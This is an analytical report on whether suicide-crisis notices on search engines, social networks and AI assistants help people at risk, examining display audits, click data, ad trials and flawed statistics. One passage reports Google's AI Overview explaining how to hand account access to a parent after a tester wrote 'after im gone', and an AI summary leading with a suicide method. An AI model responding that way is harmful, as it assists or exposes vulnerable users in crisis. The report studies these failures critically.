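# Do suicide-crisis notices change outcomes? The evidence from search engines, social media and AI assistants

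## What crisis notices are and what it would mean for them to work

A crisis-resource notice, or notice, is an automatic message that gives a crisis line or a similar service to someone whose words suggest a risk of suicide. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people help callers through a suicidal crisis. Suppose a woman in the United States types "I want to die" into Google. *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline* (Heussner, 2010) listed that phrase among the searches that brought up a red telephone icon and the number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Since July 2022 the box has given the service's new number, 988, and a link to its chat, according to *Suicide prevention resources on Google Search* (Merritt, 2022). The service is a network of more than 200 state and local centres. The woman may call, or she may scroll past the box and read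 the ordinary results. Even if she calls and is alive a year later, we can't tell from her case alone whether the box made the difference, because she might have called anyway or survived without calling.

### The forms a notice takes

The search-result box in that example is the oldest form of crisis notice. It appears only for "certain queries", and only in countries where Google partners with a crisis service. A paid search advertisement can look similar, but a charity or crisis service buys it, chooses the search words that trigger it and writes the text. *Suicide query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (eSchool News, 2010), published when Google's box was new, described it as more prominent than an advertisement.

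An interstitial is a notice on a screen that the user must pass before seeing the requested content, which makes it harder to overlook. YouTube's help page *Crisis resource panels* describes a "pause page" that can appear between a search and its results and offers a connection to a crisis service as one way to proceed. YouTube also puts panels that viewers cannot dismiss on videos about suicide and self-harm. MedCity News (2024) reported that the search notice used to be a bar across the top of the page but now fills the screen.

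On a social network, another person can trigger the notice. *Facebook users can report suicidal behavior with new online tool* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes a system in which a friend reported a post as suicidal and Facebook then emailed the person who wrote it the Lifeline's number and a link to a confidential chat with a crisis worker. That person was therefore offered help only if a friend noticed the post, and some time after writing it.

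AI assistants have added a banner beside the chat. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, a small AI model called a classifier scans conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for signs of suicidal thinking and triggers the banner. The user can dismiss it, and it will not appear again for about two hours. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner can offer a safety plan as well as helplines. A safety plan is a short document in which someone lists their own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

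An assistant can also recommend help in its reply. Anthropic shapes those replies through training and standing instructions, separately from the classifier, so a user could in principle get either the banner or the recommendation without the other. "Referral" here means a recommendation, in a notice or a chatbot's reply, to contact a person or service outside the product.

### From search boxes to AI assistants

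Google modeled its suicide box on one for poison control. In 2009 a mother wrote to the company after struggling to find the poison-control number for her daughter, and that autumn Google began showing the number above relevant searches. Employees who had been affected by suicide then suggested doing the same for suicide, according to Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010). The suicide box went live in the United States on 31 March 2010. That November Google introduced one or more of the poison, suicide and general emergency results in each of 13 more countries. Yahoo was also showing the Lifeline's number by the time Facebook launched its own tool in December 2011, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook Begins Providing Instant Chats With Suicide-Prevention Specialists*.

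Later changes mostly extended notices to more people or made them harder to miss. In 2023 Google began using ThroughLine, a New Zealand organisation that keeps a worldwide directory of helplines, to cover more languages and countries. The same directory now supplies Claude's banner. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company has trained the models behind ChatGPT since early 2023 to answer messages about self-harm with supportive language. ChatGPT can now also display a "Help is available" message with the 988 number, as shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. In April 2026 Google gave its assistant, Gemini, a "one-touch" card for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line. Once the card appears, the option stays in view for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026).

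### The claim in five premises

Heussner's report on the first box opened with the thought that it "could save lives". For notices to do that by way of crisis lines, five things have to be true:

1. The product displays the notice to people at risk.
2. Those people attend to it.
3. Some of them make an added contact, meaning a call, text or chat with a crisis service that they would not have made without the notice.
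4. The contact lowers their risk of suicide.
5. The effect is large enough to lower the number of deaths.

Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. A company can measure its display rate, the share of relevant searches, posts or messages that trigger a notice, but even at a display rate of 100%, every user could scroll past. The click-through rate, the number of clicks on a notice divided by the number of times it appeared, is better evidence of attention. But a click may only open a website, and the person may stop there. In *Connect with people you trust*, a presentation to crisis-care professionals, Schneider and O'Connor (2023) of Google warned that users who trigger Google's notice may not be ready to call a hotline. For this reason, Google had added four ready-made text messages below the notice in May 2023, for users to copy and send to someone they trust. Three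 months later, it was still collecting data on whether the messages were useful.

A person who calls after seeing a notice might have called anyway, because they already knew the number or were searching for it. If the notice did prompt the call, the call still has to help. Anthropic tells users on its help page that crisis counselling "consistently" reduces distress across studies. That is relevant to premise 4 but doesn't establish it, since a caller can feel calmer at the end of a conversation and be in as much danger a month later. Premise 5 can fail even when the other four hold, because too few people complete every step.

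A notice might also help without prompting a call. YouTube says its full-page panels are meant to help viewers "pause for a moment", and that pause might do some good by itself, as might a text to a friend or a safety plan. A finding that notices produce no extra calls would be strong evidence against the five-step argument, but it wouldn't rule out these other benefits.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

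In November 2010 Google reported that the Lifeline had seen "a 9 percent increase in legitimate calls" since the box appeared in April. The increase is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure the box's effect, because Google gave no figure for how many calls the Lifeline would have received over the same months without the box. If calls would have grown by 9 percent anyway, the box added nothing, and if they would have fallen, it added more than 9 percent. The launch also brought publicity, and Heussner's report printed the Lifeline's number, so some callers could have found it in the news.

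Random assignment lets researchers estimate what would have happened without the notice. If 200,000 people type a suicidal query and chance decides which half see a notice, the two halves will be nearly alike in age, mood, intent and everything else. If 600 people in the half with the notice call a crisis line in the following week, and 500 in the half without it do, the notice led roughly 100 more people to call. Someone who looked only at the half with the notice might have credited it with all 600 callers.

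Without random assignment, researchers have to find a comparison group. The usual problem is self-selection, where people sort themselves into groups for reasons that may also explain their outcomes. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, found that 83.7% of people who clicked on a notice also clicked on other links on the page, compared with 91.5% of those who did not click on it. This difference could mean that the notice drew people away from the other results, or that the people who clicked on it were already looking for a helpline and had less interest in the rest.

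The same researchers also had a better comparison. At the time, Google showed notices in all four places they studied, while Bing showed them in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so Bing searches in Hong Kong and Taiwan give some idea of what people do without a notice. Some self-selection remains because people choose their search engine, but it is less severe than when they choose whether to click.

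Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Search logs don't include phone calls or deaths, so Cheng and Yom-Tov looked at whether people searched about suicide again. Later searches are a surrogate outcome, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters. A surrogate can make a notice look less or more effective than it is. Someone can dial the number in a notice without clicking on anything, and that success won't appear in the logs. Someone who stops searching may have found help or may have harmed themselves, a possibility Cheng and Yom-Tov raise in discussing their own results.

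### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

Even a study that follows people beyond the screen has to choose among outcomes that differ enormously in frequency. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, SAMHSA (2026), surveyed more than 60,000 people and made these estimates for 2025:

| In the past year | Adults (18 and over) | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
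| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |

Deaths are far rarer. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) puts the provisional number of suicides in 2025 at 48,789. Compared with the survey's figures, that is about one death for every 62 people who attempted suicide and every 340 who seriously thought about it. Worldwide, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, and the WHO's *Suicide data* suggests there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult death.

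Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths do not move together, either. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide fell from 14.3 million to 13.9 million, while the number who attempted it rose from 2.2 million to 2.3 million (the 2024 figures come from the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*). Changes that small may be sampling error. The differences by age are harder to explain that way. Adolescents report attempts at about three times the adult rate, yet the highest death rate in 2024 was among people aged 80 and over. A notice that reduced suicidal thoughts among teenagers would be worth having but might barely change the number of deaths.

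In 2025, 16.5 million Americans aged 12 and over had serious thoughts of suicide. Some invented rates give a sense of how much notices might help them. Suppose that half of them see a notice, half of those attend to it, and 2% of those who attend make an added contact. That is 82,500 added contacts, enough for any crisis line to notice. If these people face the average risk for the whole 16.5 million, about 244 of them would otherwise die by suicide within the year. If contact cuts that risk by a fifth, the notices prevent about 49 deaths, or one in every thousand suicides in the country. The true figure could be several times higher, because people who search in the middle of a crisis are probably in more danger than average. It could also be lower, because each of the assumed shares might be too high.

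Saving 49 lives would easily justify a notice that costs almost nothing to display, but an effect that small would not be visible in national statistics. In July 2026, the provisional count of suicide deaths for 2025 was 35 below the 2024 total. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put it nearly 250 above. That revision was more than five times the size of the hypothetical effect. An analyst who compared national deaths before and after such a notice would almost certainly, and correctly, report finding no effect. But this would not show that the notice has no effect, which would take a study precise enough to detect a worthwhile benefit.

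## Whether notices are shown to people at risk

Google doesn't disclose what makes its suicide box appear, so outsiders have to run searches to find out. Three communication researchers, Mario Haim, Florian Arendt and Sebastian Scherr, have done much of this work, and their last large test dates from 2021. By then, people in the United States who typed an explicit query in English almost always saw the box. People who searched in another language, or who were in danger but didn't mention suicide, often didn't see it.

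### Testing the box with simulated searchers

Scherr, Arendt and Haim use agent-based testing, in which a program operates a web browser as a person would, many thousands of times, and records the results. For their 2021 test, reported in *Algorithms without frontiers*, they ran 1,607,145 Google searches from servers in 17 countries. For each search, the program opened a fresh browser with local language settings, picked a phrase at random from a list, typed it slowly into Google and scrolled through the results. It then recorded whether the suicide box had appeared. The display rate is the share of searches in which it did.

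The phrases came from three lists. "Harmful" phrases suggested that the searcher wanted to die, while "helpful" phrases, such as "how to overcome suicide thoughts", suggested that the searcher wanted help. The third list contained unrelated words, which did not trigger the box anywhere.

A test like this shows only what someone typing those words might have seen at the time. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own audit of Google's other warnings. The test also can't show how often people type those phrases. A display rate of 100% means that the box appeared for every phrase on the researchers' list, but the list may leave out much of what people in danger type.

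### Differences by language and country

*English speakers more likely to receive automated suicide prevention advice* (2018), a university summary of the researchers' first international study, gives 2017 display rates of 34% to 94% in the United States, depending on the search term, and 8% to 23% in Germany. By 2021, according to Scherr and colleagues, the rate for harmful phrases had risen by 68 percentage points in Germany, 72 in South Korea and 56 in Japan, so the earlier low figures for those countries are out of date. But the notice never appeared in Sweden, South Africa or Bahrain, and in Italy it appeared for 17% of harmful phrases and no helpful ones.

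Language made a large difference even within a country. These are the rates from one week in March 2021:

| Place and language | Harmful phrases | Helpful phrases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 100% | 68.3% |
| United States, Spanish | 94.0% | 25.4% |
| Canada, English | 100% | 68.9% |
| Canada, French | 99.3% | 62.0% |
| India, English | 100% | 68.4% |
| India, Hindi | 12.9% | 0% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% |
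| Hong Kong, English | 92.3% | 31.6% |
| Hong Kong, Cantonese or Mandarin | 0% | 0% |

The Hong Kong rows show how comparing whole countries can mislead. Cheng and Yom-Tov's comparison counted Google in Hong Kong as showing notices, but in 2021 someone searching there in Chinese would not have seen one.

In every row where the box appeared, it appeared less often for people asking for help. This is odd, since these searchers may be the readiest to call. The exact rates for helpful phrases are uncertain, though. When Scherr and colleagues reran the English phrases two weeks later, the rate fell from 69% to 37% in Canada, with similar drops in India and Singapore, but stayed at 68% in the United States. They describe display rates as very stable over time and do not explain the difference.

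### Celebrity names, drug names and despair

Small changes to a search could stop Google's suicide-prevention box from appearing. Arendt, Haim and Scherr ran 137,937 searches in German from four European countries in April 2019 for *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*. The German word for suicide brought up the box in 53% of searches in Germany and 50% in Switzerland. When the search also included the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide, the box never appeared. This matters because news of a celebrity's suicide can lead vulnerable people to imitate it. However, none of the searches took place just after such a death, when Google might behave differently.

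Later that year Haim, Scherr and Arendt, in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, ran 215,999 searches in the United States. Harmful phrases alone brought up the box 99.7% of the time. Adding the name of a drug cut the average to 24.6%, though rates ranged from 91% for one drug to zero for another. Adding an irrelevant word such as "tractor" cut the rate to 52.4%, so nearly two thirds of the drop seen with drug names came from adding any extra word.

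Arendt and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that Google compared each search with a list of phrases, so an extra word broke the match. That fits the "tractor" result but doesn't explain why a single German word triggered the box only half the time, so there was probably another cause too. Google has since begun using a language model called MUM to recognise a wider range of wording, which may have closed both gaps. The 2021 test did not include celebrity or drug names, and there appears to be no later published retest of either.

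The choice of phrases matters even more when people don't mention suicide. For *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues tried ten English queries and their Spanish equivalents on three search engines in March 2021, the same month as the big international test. Some queries came from the search histories of young people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Crisis-line information appeared for 55% of the queries on Google, 35% on Bing and 10% on DuckDuckGo. Across the three engines, it appeared for 53% of the English queries and 13% of the Spanish ones.

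These percentages come from few queries (55% on Google is 11 out of 20), but they help explain why Google scored nearly 100% in one test and about half in another in the same month. Borge and colleagues found that queries about a particular method were less likely to bring up a crisis line than general ones such as "suicide". The query "everything seems overwhelming and pointless", nearly identical to one typed by a real patient, never brought up a crisis line on any engine in either language. It was the only query that mentioned neither suicide nor a method.

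### What has changed since 2021

No one seems to have repeated the agent-based tests since. In their 2023 presentation, Schneider and O'Connor claimed "global coverage" for suicide queries but gave no display rates. If they are right, the zero display rates for Sweden and for Telugu are out of date. Confirming this would take another test of the same kind.

AI-written answers now appear at the top of many results pages. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tested Google's two AI features between May and July 2026, using American test accounts registered as belonging to children aged 11 and 15. AI Overview, the summary that appears automatically above the results, offered suitable help for 71% of explicit suicidal statements and about half of indirect ones. AI Mode, a chatbot-like page that users have to open, gave a hotline or medical referral in 96% of cases involving suicidal thoughts.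 When one tester wrote about no longer needing an email account "after im gone" and asked how to give a parent access, AI Overview explained how to set that up. Google told Common Sense Media that it had since made changes to address some of the test prompts.

These figures cover help offered by the AI features, so they aren't comparable with the earlier display rates for the box, and they can't show whether introducing AI summaries changed when the box appears. Users can't turn the summaries off, so a direct comparison is difficult, and there seems to be no published before-and-after study. The summaries can also do harm. In July 2026, Tobitt reported in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* that searches about a television presenter's brother, who had just died by suicide, brought up an AI summary that began with how he had died.

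In the United Kingdom, showing a crisis notice is no longer purely voluntary for search services. *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom, says that search services should give crisis information in response to queries about suicide methods or suicide generally. The legal duties behind this came into force in March 2025. A draft revision, Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), adds self-harm queries and applies the measure to general search services with more than seven million monthly UK users. It calls for a prominent notice with a helpline that is open 24/7, but sets no minimum display rate. Both versions define the relevant searches by subject, so a search engine could follow the measure and still show no notice to someone whose searches express hopelessness without mentioning suicide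 or self-harm.

### Who searches about suicide

People who type the same words about suicide may be writing an essay, worried about a son or grieving. In *The Needs, Use and Expectations of People Bereaved by Suicide*, an online survey, three-quarters of participants had used the internet in their bereavement, mainly to read about bereavement and suicide prevention.

Even suicidal people may not have one clear purpose when they search. The young people interviewed for *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* mostly described mixed or changeable motives. They were curious, wanted to read about others who felt the same, and were looking for help while also considering suicide as an option. They searched more when their mood was low. The researchers' labels of harmful and helpful therefore describe the wording of a phrase, and the same person might type both kinds in one evening.

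The best evidence on searches before a crisis comes from people who shared their own search records. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021) examined the Google histories of 43 people aged 15 to 30 for the three months before they entered hospital with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Twenty-seven (63%) had made searches related to suicide, and 33 had looked for mental health help or information, but only three had searched for a crisis line. This is a good argument for showing a notice, because most of these people were unlikely to find a crisis line by searching for one.

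But 16 of the 43 patients never searched about suicide, so a suicide-specific trigger would have missed them. Of the 27 who did, 14 made all of those searches at least four weeks before going into hospital. A notice could have helped those 14 if they had remembered the number or sought treatment early, but it would not have reached them at the moment of danger. Some of the patients' searches were also about a popular television drama on suicide, which many people with no suicidal thoughts were looking up too.

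*Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* (Areán, Pratap and colleagues, 2021) compared searches before 30 suicide attempts with each person's usual searches. The searches became detectably closer in meaning to suicide methods in only seven cases. *Online harms* found that, among young people in the UK who died by suicide, 11% of boys and 15% of girls were known to have searched for information about methods. The true shares are probably higher because the records were sparse, and some of the other young people will have made different searches about suicide. Even so, many of those who died may never have made a search that could trigger a notice.

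### Why most notices reach people who are not in danger

A notice system can fail to show a notice to someone at risk (a false negative) or show one to someone who isn't at risk (a false positive). The display studies can't count either error because they used simulated searchers rather than people whose risk could be measured. These studies can only show which search terms trigger a notice.

Suppose that 100,000 people search about suicide in a week and that 2,000 of them will attempt suicide within a month if nothing changes. (These numbers are invented, as no one has published a reliable figure for the share of searchers in danger.) A broad system that shows the notice to 95% of those in danger and 90% of everyone else reaches 1,900 people in danger and 88,200 who are not. It misses only 100 people in danger, but about 98% of its notices are false positives.

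If Google made the trigger far more selective, showing the notice to 80% of those in danger and only 10% of the rest, it would reach 1,600 people in danger and 9,800 others. About 86% of notices would still be false positives, because people who aren't in danger greatly outnumber those who are, and 300 more people in danger would miss the notice. The broad system reaches those 300 but shows 78,400 more notices to people who don't need them, or about 260 for each additional person in danger.

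### Showing notices widely or selectively

Whether 260 unneeded notices are acceptable depends on the downside of each one. Haim and colleagues call it apparently "negligible", which seems reasonable for a box that anyone can scroll past. A person who isn't in danger today may be next month, or may pass the number to a friend. Common Sense Media argues for "vigilance, not precision" on the same grounds and says clinical research is clear that offering crisis resources to people who don't need them does no harm. However, the two reviews it cites are about asking people about suicide, mostly by researchers and clinicians. Their findings are reassuring about raising the subject, but they don't cover automatic notices that appear repeatedly.

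Common Sense Media also estimates that about 38,000 of Google's American users die by suicide each year, and calculates that a system that caught 95% of crisis searches would still miss 1,900. That assumes all 38,000 made a crisis-related search before dying. If one in eight did, roughly the share of young people in the UK records known to have looked up methods, the number would be about 240. Even that would be worth reducing, though a notice might not have prevented each of those deaths.

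One argument for targeting notices is that someone who sees the same box during a month of research for an essay could learn to skip it, and might still skip it in a later crisis. This is plausible, but the display studies haven't tested it. Some evidence also suggests that narrower triggers reach people with more immediate needs. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that 1.93% of visits from a suicide-specific advertising campaign led to a crisis chat, compared with 0.38% from a campaign about anxiety and depression. But the evaluators could not tell who was at risk, and the broader campaign may have reached some people before they were suicidal enough to search for the word "suicide".

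More accurate targeting would probably require more than the words of a single search. Google could look for changes in a person's search history, as Areán and colleagues did, but that means monitoring private searches for signs of mental illness. Areán and colleagues asked people who had attempted suicide about this, and 40 of the 59 who answered found it acceptable for prevention if the response was gentle, such as a connection to a friend or counsellor. Respondents also worried about mistakes, privacy and heavy-handed intervention. Those worries matter little for a small box triggered by the current search, so Google can reasonably show one widely. They matter more for a notice that fills the screen, and more still for any system that contacts someone else.

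## What clicks and later searches show

The second premise is that people in danger take in the notice on their screen. It can't help them through a crisis line unless they do. Researchers have tested this premise with mouse movements, a patient survey, clicks and later searches. People usually seem to see the notice, and a small share click on it. The search data do not show whether those who click do anything they would not have done anyway.

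### Whether people see the notice

A mouse pointer tends to follow the user's eyes, so researchers can use its position as a cheap substitute for eye tracking. Youngmann and Yom-Tov (2018), in *Anxiety and Information Seeking*, collected 1,375 Bing searches from the United States that contained "commit suicide" or "kill myself". Bing displayed a helpline notice for more than 85% of them. In more than 80% of the searches, the person never saw the fifth result or anything below it. Because the notice took up room at the top, most people saw fewer than three ordinary results, and the notice was a large part of what they saw.

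A mouse pointer near a crisis notice doesn't prove that anyone read it, since people's eyes move away from the pointer when the mouse is idle. Crisis notices also often look like banners, and people tend to skip anything that looks like a banner. Web designers call this habit "banner blindness".

Patients' reports also suggest that people see notices. *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, 2025) surveyed 523 UK adults who had gone online in the past year because of their own suicidal thoughts. Of those who answered the question, 84.7% had seen a suicide-prevention message while online for this reason. Of those who had seen one, 45.4% had interacted with it, for instance by following a link or calling the number. Their median rating of the messages was 5, neither helpful nor harmful, on a scale from 0 (very helpful) to 10 (very harmful).

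The 45.4% is much higher than the click-through rates in other studies, but it is the share of people who interacted with a notice at least once in a year, while a click-through rate is the share of displays that were clicked. Someone who saw a notice 40 times and clicked it once would count towards the 45.4%, but their click-through rate would be only 2.5%. The participants also volunteered for a survey about suicide and the internet, so they may not be typical patients.

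Patients who had gone online looking for help were more likely to interact with a message. The paper's two figures, 73.6% and 49.6%, seem to mean that 73.6% of the people who interacted had been looking for help, compared with 49.6% of those who didn't interact. They can't be the interaction rates for people who were and weren't looking for help, because both are above the overall rate. If this reading is right, about 56% of those looking for help used a message, compared with about 31% of the others. The 31% is more encouraging, because people who aren't looking for help are unlikely to find a crisis line by themselves.

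### How often people click

Google doesn't appear to have published a click-through rate for its suicide box, so the most detailed public figures come from paid ads. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) report on two campaigns. The first ran in the United States for 16 days in October and November 2019. Its ad promoted the national crisis line, and clicking it opened a simple page that linked to the line. Google showed the ad when someone searched for one of 28 phrases the team had chosen, or for something close in meaning. Most of the phrases were openly suicidal or about a method or place.

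Google displayed this ad 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times, a click-through rate of 4.02%, and Google's advertising system recorded 101 calls. That is about 15 calls for every 100 clicks and 0.6 for every 100 displays. The advertising cost $13.57 per call. Someone who searched five times could count as five displays, so the share of people who called may have been higher than 0.6%. The count didn't use the crisis line's own records, so the number of callers who spoke to a counsellor is unknown.

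The second campaign ran in Australia in March 2022, and its ads linked to a website with stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to support services. Google displayed the ads 120,881 times and people clicked 6,227 times (5.15%). Of those clicks, 1,419 (22.8%) led to engagement with the site, which the researchers defined as pressing a "get help" button, downloading a file, clicking a link to call a service or staying for more than two minutes. The published results combine all four, so they don't show how many people clicked to call a service.

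About 90% of the ad displays in Australia followed searches that the researchers called low-risk, such as "feeling so alone" or "debt", which didn't mention suicide. High-risk searches, such as "I want to die", produced 3,369 displays, 118 clicks and 37 engagements. Their click-through rate was 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for low-risk searches and 6.3% for searches that asked for help with suicidal thoughts. The ads did not mention suicide, so these rates may not apply to ads that do.

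### Why a good click rate doesn't show added contacts

The randomised controlled trial in the 2023 paper's subtitle covered only the Australian campaign, which randomised people only after they clicked on the ad. Google sent half of them to a general version of the website and half to a version tailored to their age. The general version did slightly better with low-risk searchers (23.9% of clicks led to engagement, compared with 20.2% for the tailored version), and there was no clear difference for the other groups. This was a fair test of the two versions, but everyone in it had already clicked on the ad. Neither campaign had a comparison group of people who made the same searches but saw no ad.

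Onie and colleagues instead compared their results with an average for search ads across all industries, in which 3.17% of displays led to a click and 3.75% of clicks led to the action the advertiser wanted. Per display, the American campaign achieved its intended action about five times as often as the average ad, and the Australian one nearly ten times as often. The Australian result is partly due to counting two minutes of reading as a success, since advertisers usually want something harder to get.

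Even with identical definitions, the benchmark wouldn't show how many contacts the ads added. That depends on how many suicidal people would have called without the ads, and the benchmark only measures how people respond to other advertisements. For example, if an ad appeared only when someone searched for a crisis line by name, most people who saw it might click and call. That rate would beat any industry average, but almost all of them would have called anyway. Four of the 28 American phrases were requests for help, so some of the 101 callers would probably have called without the ad too.

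Google's own notice was probably on the page much of the time, though the researchers couldn't tell when. They argue that if it was there, some people skipped it and used the ad. This is a fair inference, and it suggests that a message with different wording can reach people who pass over the notice. The American ad described the line as anonymous and open at all hours, which may be one reason. But some of these people might have used the notice if the ad had not been there, in which case the ad changed which link they used without leading to any extra calls.

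The absence of the notice doesn't establish that the ad led someone to seek help who otherwise would not have, although Onie and colleagues argue that it does. The person might have known the number or found it in the ordinary results. If 90 of the 101 callers would have called anyway, the campaign added 11 calls at a cost of about $125 each, but if only 20 would have, it added 81 at about $17 each. The study's data are consistent with both possibilities.

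### Whether the message should mention suicide

The Australian ads avoided the word "suicide". In August 2022 the same team ran a second set that used it, with openings such as "Are you feeling suicidal?" and otherwise similar text. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language*, compared the two sets:

| Type of search | Clicks per display, suicide not mentioned | Clicks per display, suicide mentioned | Engagements per display, not mentioned | Engagements per display, mentioned |
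|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5.11% | 2.77% | 1.12% | 0.59% |
| High-risk | 3.50% | 4.93% | 1.10% | 2.13% |
| Seeking help | 6.33% | 8.85% | 1.88% | 2.23% |

(One paragraph of the paper swaps the click rates for high-risk and help-seeking searches. The table follows the 2023 data and the later tests in the same paper, which agree with each other.)

Explicit wording roughly halved engagement after low-risk searches and roughly doubled it after high-risk ones. The doubling is uncertain because it is based on only 44 clicks and 19 engagements with the explicit ads. The earlier rate would have produced about 10 engagements. The rise in high-risk clicks had a P value of .052, meaning that if the wording had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

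The two sets of ads also ran five months apart, without random assignment. A general change between March and August would probably have moved all three groups in the same direction, so their moving in opposite directions is some evidence that the wording mattered. But Google may have matched the ads to a different mix of searches the second time, which could have affected each group differently.

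The fall in clicks among low-risk searchers is based on far more data but is harder to interpret. The explicit wording may have filtered out people who didn't need the ad, since someone who searches for "debt" and isn't suicidal has good reason to ignore an ad that asks about feeling suicidal. It may also have put off people who were suicidal but didn't think of themselves that way, as some of the project's advisers with experience of suicidal thoughts had feared. Click rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

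The results after high-risk and help-seeking searches matter more for crisis notices, because search engines mostly show these notices to people who have mentioned suicide. The evidence modestly supports using the word "suicide" with people who have already used it. Softer wording might work better in notices shown to people who express only loneliness or hopelessness.

### People who call without clicking

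Click data leave out people who see the number on a notice and dial it without clicking. Similarly, according to Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, people who want a quick answer, such as the date of the next full moon, may be satisfied with what they see on the results page and not click further.

Clicks capture more of the calls on mobile phones than on desktop computers. Google's *Click-to-call emergency information* (2011) announced that people could tap the numbers in its emergency results to place a call. Click-through rates from phones and desktop computers therefore measure different things. Phone records still miss anyone who writes the number down for later or calls from another phone. A redesign could lower the click-through rate while raising the number of calls, for example by replacing a website link with a large, readable number.

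Calls made without a click could be numerous compared with the clicks. In Cheng and Yom-Tov's Bing data, about 780 of 49,950 people (1.6%) clicked on the notice, a figure implied by the paper's test statistics but not reported in it. Nobody knows what percentage of the others dialled without clicking, but even 1% would add about 490 callers, perhaps more than the number of clickers who called.

A click may also not lead to contact. In the American ad campaign, about 85 of every 100 clicks did not lead to a recorded call. There could therefore be more or fewer contacts than clicks, and a low click-through rate is weak evidence that people are ignoring a notice.

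### What people search for afterwards

Search logs also record what people look up next. Cheng and Yom-Tov seem to be the only researchers who have used these logs to test crisis notices. They conclude in their abstract that notices "are not associated with harm" and that any positive change in search behaviour is small, but the data don't support either conclusion that firmly.

The main dataset contained every Bing search in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan between November 2016 and August 2017, along with the pages Bing displayed and the ones people clicked. A second, much smaller dataset came from people who had agreed to share their activity through an Internet Explorer toolbar, and it covered other search engines as well as Bing.

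To identify suicide-related searches in English, the researchers used queries that triggered Bing's notice in June 2017. For Chinese, they used queries that triggered Google's notice in Hong Kong and Taiwan. This gave them hundreds of terms, but it also meant that nearly every English-language search in the Bing data came with a notice. Almost nobody in the United States or the United Kingdom had made a similar search without seeing one, which left few people for comparison.

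#### Clickers and non-clickers

According to the abstract, displaying notices was not associated with a change in later suicide searches (P = .42). But the only test in the paper with that result compares people who clicked the notice with people who did not. Of those who clicked, 38.6% searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not.

This compares people who clicked a notice with people who didn't, but the abstract presents it as a result about showing the notice. Nearly everyone in both groups had presumably seen one. If seeing it had calmed or upset all of them equally, whether or not they clicked, the two percentages would still be about the same.

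The result is imprecise even as a test of clicking. With only about 780 clickers, the 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 5 percentage points fewer repeat searchers among the clickers to about 2 points more. Even a clear difference could have arisen because people who chose to click already differed from those who didn't.

#### The effect of displaying a notice

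Cheng and Yom-Tov tried to estimate the effect of displaying the notice by modeling whether a person would click on a given page in the results. The model included the notice, the region, the page's rank, its stance on suicide and the time of the search. Across 20,077,272 observations, the coefficient for the notice was 9.3, with a standard error of 34.

A standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate, and here it is more than three times the estimate itself. In this kind of model, a coefficient of 9.3 means that the notice multiplies the odds of a click by about 11,000, which nobody would believe. The confidence interval stretches from a multiplier of practically zero to one with more than 30 digits. (The paper reports a P value above .99. The coefficient and standard error imply about .78, but neither would change the conclusion.)

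This is because Bing showed notices in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan. A searcher's region therefore almost determined whether they saw a notice, and the model could not separate the two effects. Its coefficients for Hong Kong and Taiwan were both about −10, also with standard errors of 34. Raising the coefficients for the notice, Hong Kong and Taiwan by five and lowering the baseline by five would hardly change the model's predictions. Twenty million more observations with the same pattern would not have helped. The paper correctly describes the notice as "not statistically significantly associated" with clicking, but the model could not have detected an effect of any realistic size.

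The researchers used another model to predict whether people would search for suicide methods or for prevention resources in the next seven days. For method searches, they published only the statistically significant factors, which did not include the notice. For prevention searches, the only significant factor was the share of displayed pages that discouraged suicide. They gave no estimate for the notice in either case, so readers cannot tell whether its effect was close to zero or just uncertain. The factors listed for this model also don't include region, so any estimate for the notice would have mixed its effect with every other difference between English-speaking and Chinese-speaking searchers.

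In that model, people who typed "kill myself" appeared to be about half as likely as others to go on to search for methods, which bears on using later searches to measure success. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people had found what they wanted or had already harmed themselves. A simpler explanation may be that the model has a separate entry for the word "kill", which raised the likelihood about 2.4 times. Anyone who typed the phrase also typed the word, so if the model counted both, the combined effect is an increase of about 27% rather than a drop.

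### Comparing Bing with Google

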